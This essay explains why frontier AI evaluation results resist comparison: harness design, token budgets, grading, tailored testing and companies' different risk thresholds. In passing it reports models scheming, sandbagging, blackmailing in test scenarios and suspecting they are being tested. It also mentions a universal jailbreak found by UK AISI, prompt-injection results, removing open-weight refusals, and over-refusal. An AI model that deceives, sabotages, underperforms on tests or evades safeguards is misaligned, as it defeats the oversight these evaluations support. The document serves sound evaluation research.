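In tests of factual accuracy without web search, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Which model looks better depends on how much worse one considers a false answer than no answer, and Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have taken different views on this when training their models.

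The last area was scheming, such as lying about a task or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI ran each of 13 artificial scenarios 100 times and found almost no overall difference between the two companies' models.

### Why the results still did not give a ranking

Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons. OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company knew its own models better and had more access to them. Bowman and colleagues likewise prioritised broad impressions of behaviour.

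Running the same test on every model was not enough to ensure comparable results, because Anthropic had built its harness for Claude. The harness passed tool commands as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's own tool-calling system, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations. Bowman and colleagues thought this complicated the tests that relied heavily on tools but did not substantially change the results on misuse or sycophancy.

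Poor tool use can also make a model look safer, because a model that cannot complete an ordinary task will usually fail to carry out secret sabotage during it. One test measured whether models could do both, and the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to how well the models performed generally in the test harness, which did not preserve OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns.

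Tests written against one company's models can have the opposite bias. OpenAI's testers found many of their system-prompt attacks by working on OpenAI models, then replayed the conversations to Claude. This made the test harder for OpenAI's models, whose weaknesses the testers had already found. Claude's strong results are therefore little evidence of how it would have done if the testers had spent as long looking for its weaknesses.

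Grading errors also affected the comparison. OpenAI gave the models 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms, and scored the replies with an automated grader. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. Staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. It often marked a polite change of subject as compliance, and the Claude models replied that way more often.

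Anthropic also turned extended reasoning off for its own models in its main test, while OpenAI usually left it on when testing Claude. In one OpenAI test, where users tried to persuade a mathematics tutor to give away answers, Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Opus 4 with it. Combining results from the two reports would in effect mix different versions of Claude.

Model rankings differed even between two of Anthropic's own tests. The model o3 did better than the Claude 4 models in one, but not in the other, where an automated investigator searched freely for bad behaviour over 50 sessions per model.

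The exercise was still useful. It revealed that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a large weakness against misuse, a finding that fitted OpenAI's own research priorities, and both companies found faults in their tests. The results support conclusions about large differences in behaviour much better than they support a ranking of models with similar scores. OpenAI concluded that more standard evaluation software would make such exercises easier. Bowman and colleagues expected this kind of close coordination to remain a small part of their work because of the effort involved, and thought that publishing test materials would reach more testers.

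### Why developers change their methods

Some changes clearly improve a test. OpenAI's move to the harder virology format is one, since SecureBio's results showed that the easier format missed a difference between two models. Anthropic added harder tests of its safeguards for Opus 4.6 and longer conversations about elections for Opus 5. Outsiders can judge such changes if the developer explains what was wrong with the old test. A developer that also runs the old test once more can show how much of the change in score came from the new test.

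New model features force other changes. When a model has a reasoning mode, the developer has to decide whether to turn it on for testing, and a test that worked for one model may not run on another. Anthropic had to modify one set of scenarios before it could use them on o3 and o4-mini. In the modified scenarios, o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic warned that neither figure was directly comparable with those for other models. The documents can establish that a feature is new, but not that the chosen setting was the only reasonable one.

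The same test can measure different things in different models. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.2's improvement in the sandbox test could partly reflect this suspicion, even if every scenario stayed the same.

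Launch pressure could plausibly explain some differences in method, but this is harder to prove. A team might plan ten trials, lose several to a computer failure a few days before release, and publish an average of five. Anthropic corrected its Opus 4.6 card on 6, 10 and 17 February 2026, within two weeks of publishing it. One correction changed a score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Such small errors could come from haste, but a careful company would also find and fix them in a document of more than 200 pages. Only internal schedules and run records could show whether a deadline had changed a method.

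The most serious possibility is that a developer tries several settings and publishes only the best score. Chance alone would then raise the result. In the earlier coding example, the best of four equally good settings, each with five trials, would beat the true average by about half a point. Settings that affect performance, such as the amount of reasoning, could raise the result much more.

The published changes in how Claude models were tested on SWE-bench Verified do not establish that the developer chose methods because they gave higher scores. Maximum reasoning effort probably helped the later models, but it is also a sensible way to measure the most a model can do. Cutting the number of trials from 25 to five gave no advantage on average. An outsider would need the scores that the developer obtained but did not publish to prove that it selected methods this way.

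Selective emphasis is easier to detect, because all the results are public. Anthropic highlighted in its summary that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, pointed to less favourable findings in the same card, including weaker blocking of prompt injection and a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Both accounts can be accurate, because they concern different tests.

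Which results flatter a developer also depends on the audience. Anthropic promoted Mythos 5.2 as its best model for cybersecurity engineering after it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), a footnote added that the two models were roughly level on Anthropic's other evaluations of this capability. Customers who want to find faults in their own software would welcome the higher figure, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks would find the footnote more reassuring. A developer may therefore have reasons to make the same capability look large in an advertisement and small in a risk assessment.

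## Equal test conditions and strongest performance

A developer can make a model look more or less capable by varying the effort put into elicitation. Elicitation includes writing good prompts, supplying suitable tools, allowing a large enough inference budget and building a good harness.

Elicitation makes it hard to compare models fairly. If testers give every model the same harness and budget, the setup may suit some models better than others. If they give each model the setup that suits it best, they come closer to measuring what each can do, but one model may then score higher only because better engineers worked on its harness.

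### Two systems and a danger threshold

Suppose an evaluator tests two systems on a set of hacking tasks, and experts consider any system that can score 65 too dangerous to release without strong safeguards.

| | Score in a shared harness | Score in its own best harness |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 70 |
| System B | 50 | 60 |

A regulator assessing whether either system is dangerous needs the right-hand column, where A is above the threshold, because the shared harness would have made both look safe. A business that plans to use a basic setup similar to the shared harness needs the left-hand column and should choose B. If it is willing to build a harness for the system it buys, A is probably the better choice.

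A lower threshold for the shared harness would not solve the regulator's problem. Because the harness reverses the ranking of A and B, any threshold low enough to catch A (40 or less) would also catch B, which scores below 65 even at its best.

If the test is sound, A's 70 in the right-hand column shows that A can reach the threshold of 65, while B's 60 shows only that nobody has yet got B that far. If A's developer spent three months on its harness and B's developer spent a week, more work might take B over the threshold too. Someone advertising A could also compare its 70 with B's 50 from the left-hand column and claim a 20-point lead, which neither column supports.

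### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

In May 2026, OpenAI proposed that evaluators choose the harness according to what they want to claim:

| Claim | Setup | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task at its strongest | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, the effort and cost, and why the setup is a good stand-in for the claimed capability |
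| One system outperforms another under the same conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | The setup, the cost and the known limitations |
| A system's safeguards can withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack that such an attacker could mount | The model behaviour, safeguards, method of attack and budget |

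In the invented example, the scores of 70 and 60 support claims of the first kind, and the scores of 40 and 50 support a claim of the second kind. OpenAI would also let evaluators compare systems, each in its own best setup, if they label this a comparison of whole systems.

For claims about capability, OpenAI treats avoidable weak elicitation as a measurement failure. It gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better in simulated networks when the harness used compaction, a way of keeping the important parts of a long run when the full record is too long for the model to read at once. OpenAI also wants evaluators to describe a score as a lower bound if it was still rising at the largest budget tested.

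Safeguards need to be tested with the skill and resources a likely attacker would have. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a harness that inserted the jailbreak into each conversation and kept it there across turns. A standard harness with simple prompts would have shown only that the safeguards resist simple prompts. OpenAI also warns that testers with far more resources than any likely attacker could exaggerate the danger.

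The scheme does not cover how to choose a harness for testing whether a model misbehaves of its own accord. OpenAI leaves that question to further research.

OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own harness for coding agents, and suggests the open-source version as a shared harness for comparing different companies' agents. The first request is reasonable, because many customers will use the models through Codex and a cruder harness could hide what the models can do. It may even work against OpenAI in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a higher score is bad news. The second suggestion is more questionable. OpenAI develops Codex for its own models, so using it for everyone could distort the comparison. Anthropic saw this kind of problem in 2025, when OpenAI's models made tool mistakes in a harness built for Claude. OpenAI would also benefit commercially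 if Codex became the standard. Its scheme allows evaluators to agree on several harnesses from different sources before they see any results, which would be fairer.

### How much the budget changes a score

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied how budgets affect the results of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The researchers, from UK AISI, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in the same simple harness. They added existing AISI results for ten models on 71 short hacking tasks and for five models on the 32-step simulated network attack.

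Each run could use between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The harness summarised earlier work when a run grew too long, and on the five main benchmarks a model could submit up to 999 answers. Half of those runs gave the model feedback after each submission on whether its answer was right. The table compares scores at the study's own limit with scores at the largest budget evaluators usually allow.

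| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Increase in budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
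| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 ± 0.3 |

On HealthBench, a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference, so more tokens seem to help little there, at least in this harness. The gain on TerminalBench was also small, but the budget rose by less than half, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The two large gains are uncertain because their margins of error are almost as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The evidence of gains is stronger for hacking, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the short tasks.

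McFadyen and colleagues also found that a fixed budget can understate the performance of newer models more than that of older ones. For example, if an old model solved 30% of tasks on a small budget and 32% on a large one, and a new model solved 35% and 55%, the improvement between models would be five points on the small budget and 23 on the large one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. Newer models generally solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably, but they did not always need fewer tokens. The pattern did not hold on HealthBench, where every model levelled off early.

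Fixed token budgets also cut off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute and millions on an hour-long task, and would use billions on a week-long one. The simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

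The token budget therefore affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. AISI estimated that, 80% of the time, the best models could complete hacking tasks about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours long with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If capability appeared to double every five months at the smaller budget, it would appear to double about every three at the larger one. The 14-hour figure calls for caution because it exceeds the longest task in AISI's set, which takes a person 12 hours.

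### How much the harness changes a ranking

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026), an independent researcher, kept the models and questions the same and changed the harness. Starace registered the design in advance and tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants that often require web searches and reading files. Each model attempted each question three times in each of three harnesses. In the first, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, it takes the roles of planner, actor and checker. In the third, it writes a full plan and then carries it out.

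These are the scores of the three companies' leading models on the 86 harder questions:

| Model | Think and act | Planner, actor and checker | Plan, then carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

A different model comes first in each harness, but the margins of error of the top two models overlap in every column, so chance could explain which one comes first. Chance is much less likely to explain why Opus 4.7 is 21 points behind GPT-5.5 in the first harness and about level with it in the third. If testers took each model's best score from the three harnesses, all three models would be within four points of one another.

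The size of the effect depends on some disputable choices. The table leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, all on Anthropic's models. If Starace had counted those runs as failures, the gap between Opus 4.7's best and worst harness would have been 14 points instead of 28, and GPT-5.5 would have come first in the second harness. The first harness also had different tools from the other two, so its low scores may not be due to its structure alone. And all the models ran with reasoning turned off, which is not how most people would use them for hard tasks.

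Starace had expected the most capable models to depend least on their harness, but on the harder questions Opus 4.7 depended on it more than any other model. This dependence may therefore persist as models improve.

Some evidence suggests that rankings are more stable than this. Starace cites a larger study by Ndzomga, with 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, in which changing the harness made scores harder to predict but largely preserved the order of the systems. A harness may therefore reorder models with similar scores without changing the order of those that are far apart. A stable ranking would help a buyer, but a regulator could not use it to determine whether the leading system had passed 65.

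### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, argued publicly over the same question. ARC-AGI-3 tests capability, not safety. Models play unfamiliar puzzle games and have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, as it does in its own products. On the public set of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

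ARC Prize replied that using the same settings for everyone, with no company-specific features, keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The two sides also disagreed about whether the shared interface was neutral or an older design that lacked features available for Claude.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both under equal conditions and for its strongest performance. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. These scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap, since Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6% when effort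 was at its maximum in both.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure and presented the benchmark as solved. Many news reports then compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including TNW's, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times as high. The best earlier result in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) was 30.2%, at high effort, the only level ARC Prize had time to test. Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" setting, although the two companies' effort settings may not be equivalent.

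If ARC-AGI-3 had been a danger test with a threshold of 65%, Astra would have scored just below the threshold with the standard harness and far above it with the second. The standard harness is more useful for ranking, though, because a test can't show which system is better when strong elicitation brings them all close to full marks. As its reasoning effort changed, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the second.

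AISI faced the same problem with its hacking tasks. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. AISI said that without the limit, the models would fail too rarely for it to calculate how long a task they could handle. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses and clearly labels each.

### What performance curves can settle

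McFadyen and colleagues recommend replacing the single score with a curve that shows how performance changes as the budget grows. To draw one, testers give each run a large budget and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget *t* is then:

score at *t* = runs that succeeded within *t* tokens ÷ all runs

Suppose a model attempts four tasks. It solves one after 1 million tokens, another after 4 million and a third after 20 million, and never solves the fourth. Its score is 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 4 million and 75% at 20 million. Testers can therefore find the score at every smaller budget from one set of long runs, although a model might work differently if it were told that its budget was small.

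Plotting scores as a curve against budget, instead of reporting a single score, lets readers compare two models at any budget that both curves cover, even if the testers stopped at different points. Readers can also choose the budget that matches a particular attacker's resources, and see whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or too few tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points, a little over five in this example. If the danger threshold were 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, but a report that gave only the 2-million-token score would not show this.

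The end of the curve of score against token budget shows whether the testers stopped too soon. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and treat the curve as nearly flat if the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that went from 60% to 63% over the last doubling would be gaining about ten points per tenfold increase, so 63% would be only a lower bound on its best score.

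The cost of such tests varies widely. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which any large developer could easily afford. Harder tests cost more. ARC Prize spent about $17,000 to $50,000 on Astra for each combination of harness and reasoning effort. Because each doubling of the budget adds only a similar number of points, the last few points are the most expensive. AISI is trying to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs, and to find the smallest budget that still gives informative results.

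### Why a shared protocol is not enough

Giving every model the same number of tokens can still favour some models over others, because testers must also decide how a model may use them. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth of the tokens each, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the tokens raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, it raised the average by less than three points and lowered the scores of the three newest models. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, so a protocol with many short runs would tend to make progress look slower.

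Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers added 25.2 points when it was told whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack has worked, but much less so for someone who asks a difficult biology question and cannot check the answer. Runs that use the same number of tokens may also differ in cost. In Starace's study, each correct answer to the harder questions cost between $0.23 and $1.20, depending on the model and harness.

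A more fundamental problem is that a curve shows how a model performs in only one harness. System A's curve might level off at 45 in the shared harness, however many tokens it was allowed, because the harness kept deleting its reasoning. A regulator might mistake 45 for the limit of A's ability, although A can score 70 in another harness. McFadyen and colleagues say that the shared setup in their own study made models easier to compare but did not guarantee that any of them performed at its best. They describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

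A regulator would therefore need curves from a shared harness to rank the systems, and each system's results in the strongest setup anyone can find to judge whether it passes a threshold. The shared harness would have to stay the same from one release to the next, unless testers re-ran older models after each change, as METR did in January. Finding the strongest setups would take more skilled work. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning harnesses for two models in its main study of time horizons, and did less for the others. OpenAI considers it impractical to build the best harness for every combination of task and system.

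Neither set would prove that a system is incapable of something, because someone might later build a better harness. But reports can at least state how hard the testers tried. OpenAI wants them to list the model's reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards, number of attempts and budget. Academic papers often omit even the most basic of these. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models said whether reasoning was on or off.

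## Fitting the test to the system as deployed

Even the strongest harness may be very different from the product people use. The same model can answer customers' questions for a bank, write code with access to a company's servers, or run on a stranger's computer, and it can do different kinds of harm in each setting. Supporters of tailored evaluation, which means designing a test for one system as people will use it, therefore conclude that a standard test can mislead.

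Advocates of tailored tests argue that the harm a system does depends on its users, tools, access and safeguards as well as on the model. A standard test fixes these conditions, which may differ from those of a given deployment, so its score may not reflect the risk in use.

### How strong the argument is

Plenty of evidence suggests that harm depends on more than the model. For example, hidden instructions worked far more often on Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer than when it worked in a restricted coding environment. The kind of user matters too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites earlier work in which all five models tested gave less information about a clinical case when a patient asked than when a doctor did.

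For some harms, though, the model matters far more than the deployment conditions. A model that cannot find a flaw in a server will not become dangerous at hacking because its users have changed. Conditions matter most when a model is capable of harm but something else, such as a filter or a lack of tools, prevents it.

The claim that a standard test fixes the conditions is also largely true. In April 2024, MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks for the computing industry, described its first safety benchmark in IEEE Spectrum. The benchmark covered typical, malicious and vulnerable users, but only those in Western Europe or North America who were chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. MLCommons chose this case partly because suitable material already existed, and it accepted that the right test often depends on the use. A Brazilian hospital could have learned little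 from a good score about an assistant that reads patients' records in Portuguese.

A standard can include several sets of conditions, and MLCommons planned to add more, but no standard could cover every combination. For example, five kinds of user, six sets of tools, four levels of access and three sets of safeguards make 360 combinations.

The conclusion that a standard score may not describe the risk is much weaker than it sounds, because it only states a possibility. If changing the conditions barely changes the score, the standard test is still a good guide. Finding out how much scores change requires experiments.

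### How far safety scores survive a change of harness

Gringras ran such an experiment on six models: Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered the same benchmark questions in four configurations:

- **Direct:** the model simply answers the question.
- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and acting, with a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the question's text.
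- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers.

The questions came from four safety benchmarks, which measured social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored evaluations. The exclusions included all of Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy results, because an older Gemini model had produced them by mistake.

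Before collecting the data, Gringras registered the main hypotheses and decided to treat a difference as negligible if it was reliably smaller than two percentage points. Across all benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct and 75.0% under multi-agent, so both harnesses met the test for equivalence. Map-reduce lowered the share to 68.6%, a fall of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

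Scores on some individual benchmarks changed more than the averages did. The table shows the changes relative to direct answers, in percentage points. A minus sign means a less safe score.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Common misconceptions | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusing the right requests | −5 | 0 | +7 |

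Only four of the 12 differences met the two-point test. Multi-agent looks neutral overall mainly because its gains on two benchmarks offset most of its loss on social bias. Some of that apparent loss of safety is probably excessive caution rather than prejudice. The critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose answer was in the text, but accuracy rose slightly on questions where the right answer was that the text did not say. In a further experiment, stronger instructions to look for bias raised the share of answerable questions answered "unknown" from 9.4% to 31.6%.

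Individual models also moved in opposite directions. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the five-model average by less than half a point, but it made Opus 4.6 much worse and Llama 4 much better:

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, direct | Non-sycophantic answers, map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
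| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

A business that chose Opus 4.6 for its direct score and then ran it under map-reduce would be using the third-best of the five models on this measure. Opus 4.6's 38-point lead over Llama 4 would shrink to about two points.

### When the harness changes the question

Part of the fall under map-reduce came from how the harness handled multiple-choice questions. When the model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies that worked on the parts received an open-ended question. Only the last step, which combined their work, had the options. Gringras used 200 questions on bias and misconceptions to test a version that gave every copy the options. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the fall for four of the five models, but none of it for Llama 4.

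This led Gringras to test the effect of format separately. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, with the items otherwise identical. The open-ended versions produced safer scores on bias (99.2% against 94.3%), misconceptions (85.0% against 79.3%) and sycophancy (53.3% against 33.7%). On general knowledge, the multiple-choice score was 9.2 points higher.

The format also changed the ranking. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score in multiple-choice form, with 57.1% compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.6, but in open-ended form Opus 4.6 scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%.

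A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effect of the format with the effect of the scoring. They do not show that the models behaved more safely when they answered freely. Whatever the cause, a model's multiple-choice score may be many points away from what it would get on open-ended questions, and most people use chatbots by typing questions and reading prose.

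### Support for both sides

A supporter of standard tests can point out that two of the three harnesses changed the average score by less than one point. The direct scores would have been enough for a researcher who wanted to know whether models in general become less safe inside a simple reasoning loop. The study was also a standardised test. Gringras could show that models react differently to harnesses only because every model answered the same questions in the same four configurations.

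An average across models can hide how each one changes. In the multi-agent harness, GPT-5.2's overall score fell by 3.9 points, while Llama 4's rose by 3.8. GPT-5.2's score on social bias alone fell by 11.9 points. A buyer or regulator concerned with one product would need results for that product's model in the harness it uses.

Gringras also estimated how reliable a single combined safety score would be, using a measure called the generalizability coefficient:

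*G* = variation due to the models ÷ (variation due to the models + variation due to the choice of tests)

*G* ranges from 0, where models' relative positions depend entirely on which benchmarks and harnesses the testers pick from a wider pool, to 1, where their positions stay the same whatever the testers pick. The estimate was 0.251, which is poor, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, partly because the calculation could use only five models. The study therefore cannot establish whether a combined score is nearly useless or very good. That uncertainty is a reason not to base a release decision on such a score, but it does not prove that every combined score is unreliable. Gringras estimates that *G* would rise to about 0.51 with twice as many harnesses and three times as many benchmarks, so a broader standard test might work better.

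The study has other limits. Gringras worked alone and built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. The prompts and scoring rules might therefore suit Opus in ways that are hard to detect. Without Opus, the fall under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of the other two harnesses are no longer statistically significant. The code is public, so an independent team could repeat the work.

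The benchmarks also measure fairly mild problems. None tests whether a model can help to make a weapon or break into a network, and a change of harness might affect scores on such tests differently. The 7.3-point figure also applies to one particular design. On 50 bias questions, Gringras's map-reduce harness lowered DeepSeek's score by 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, a framework for building AI agents, lowered it by 4. The LangChain version let every copy of the model see the original question. A standard "map-reduce test" would therefore not have predicted the results of both products.

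### One model, released in two ways

Changing who controls the model can matter more than any of these harnesses. Suppose a developer has a model that can give useful help with dangerous biology. The developer could offer it through a monitored interface, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download.

Testers send the model 1,000 harmful requests, and it refuses 900. On the interface, a filter blocks 95 of the 100 dangerous answers, so five reach the user. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter and get all 100. That person can also retrain the model to stop refusing, which may take little effort, and it might then answer almost every request.

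| Release | Remaining protection | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored interface | Refusals and filter | 5 (0.5%) |
| Open weights, unchanged | Refusals | 100 (10%) |
| Open weights, retrained by a user | None | Up to 1,000 (100%) |

A standard test of the model alone would give a figure of 10%. That is 20 times too high for the interface and could be ten times too low for the open weights. The table also leaves out other advantages of the interface, where the developer can suspend users who keep trying and improve the filter when someone gets past it. With open weights, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

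The two releases therefore need different tests. For the interface, skilled attackers should try to defeat the whole product, including its monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing systems as well as models because leading developers' products rarely expose a model without safeguards. For open weights, tests of filters are irrelevant. Testers should remove the model's refusals and find out the most it can do with good tools.

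A developer that offers its model only through an interface still needs some of the second kind of test, because anyone who stole the weights would get the model without its filter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats product use and theft as separate routes to harm and recommends that developers argue convincingly that neither makes a catastrophe significantly more likely.

So tailoring matters more for tests of safeguards than for tests of raw capability. Both releases contain the same model, so its capabilities without safeguards are relevant to both. If the model performed too poorly to help anyone make a weapon, even after serious elicitation, neither release would pose much of this risk, and a common capability test could establish that for both.

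### Why a common test would not give a common verdict

Even if every developer ran the same test on systems deployed in the same way, they could still reach different decisions, because each sets its own threshold for when a capability requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies.

In biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's policy both distinguish between known and new threats, but they draw the lines differently:

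| Developer | Known threats | New threats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model could meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat | Critical: the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one |
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | The model could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse |

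If a common test showed that a model could help science graduates grow a known pathogen but not spread it, the model would meet OpenAI's definition of High, read literally. It would not meet Anthropic's threshold, which also requires help with using the weapon. A model that helped an expert design a new pathogen, but not produce or release it, might also meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's threshold.

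Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels, which an earlier version defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures to reduce it. To set them, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and works out the minimum capabilities each would require. It groups biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, whereas OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities together. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it was still developing tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

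In cybersecurity, OpenAI again uses the High and Critical levels. Under its general definitions, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could create unprecedented new routes. Google DeepMind also has a cyber category, but its general definition does not depend on whether the route is new. If a model made familiar attacks far cheaper and more common, OpenAI might rate it High rather than Critical, while Google DeepMind would have to assess how much severe harm could follow without safeguards.

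A hacking score cannot show whether a route to harm is unprecedented. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company relied on experts' assessments as well as its own tests when it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra.

The companies disagree about which risks need a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, notes that Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation among its misuse risks. OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its framework. A high score on a common persuasion test could therefore require a formal response from Google DeepMind but not from OpenAI.

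Thresholds also change within a company. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026 to more closely match the threat it was worried about. The same test result could therefore have led to different decisions in April and June.

Common tests would still be useful despite these differences. If the results were comparable, a regulator could apply its own threshold to all of them, and readers could see which developers were more cautious. But a common method would not lead developers to the same decisions unless somebody also set a common threshold.

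### When developers set their own examination

A developer that tailors its tests chooses which users, tools and attackers to simulate, and often the pass mark too, so it can design a test it expects to pass. Suppose a company tests a companion chatbot on adult volunteers who each chat for ten minutes. If many of its real users are teenagers who chat for hours, the test fits the product described in the company's plans but misses the main danger. Bank supervisors face a similar problem when banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

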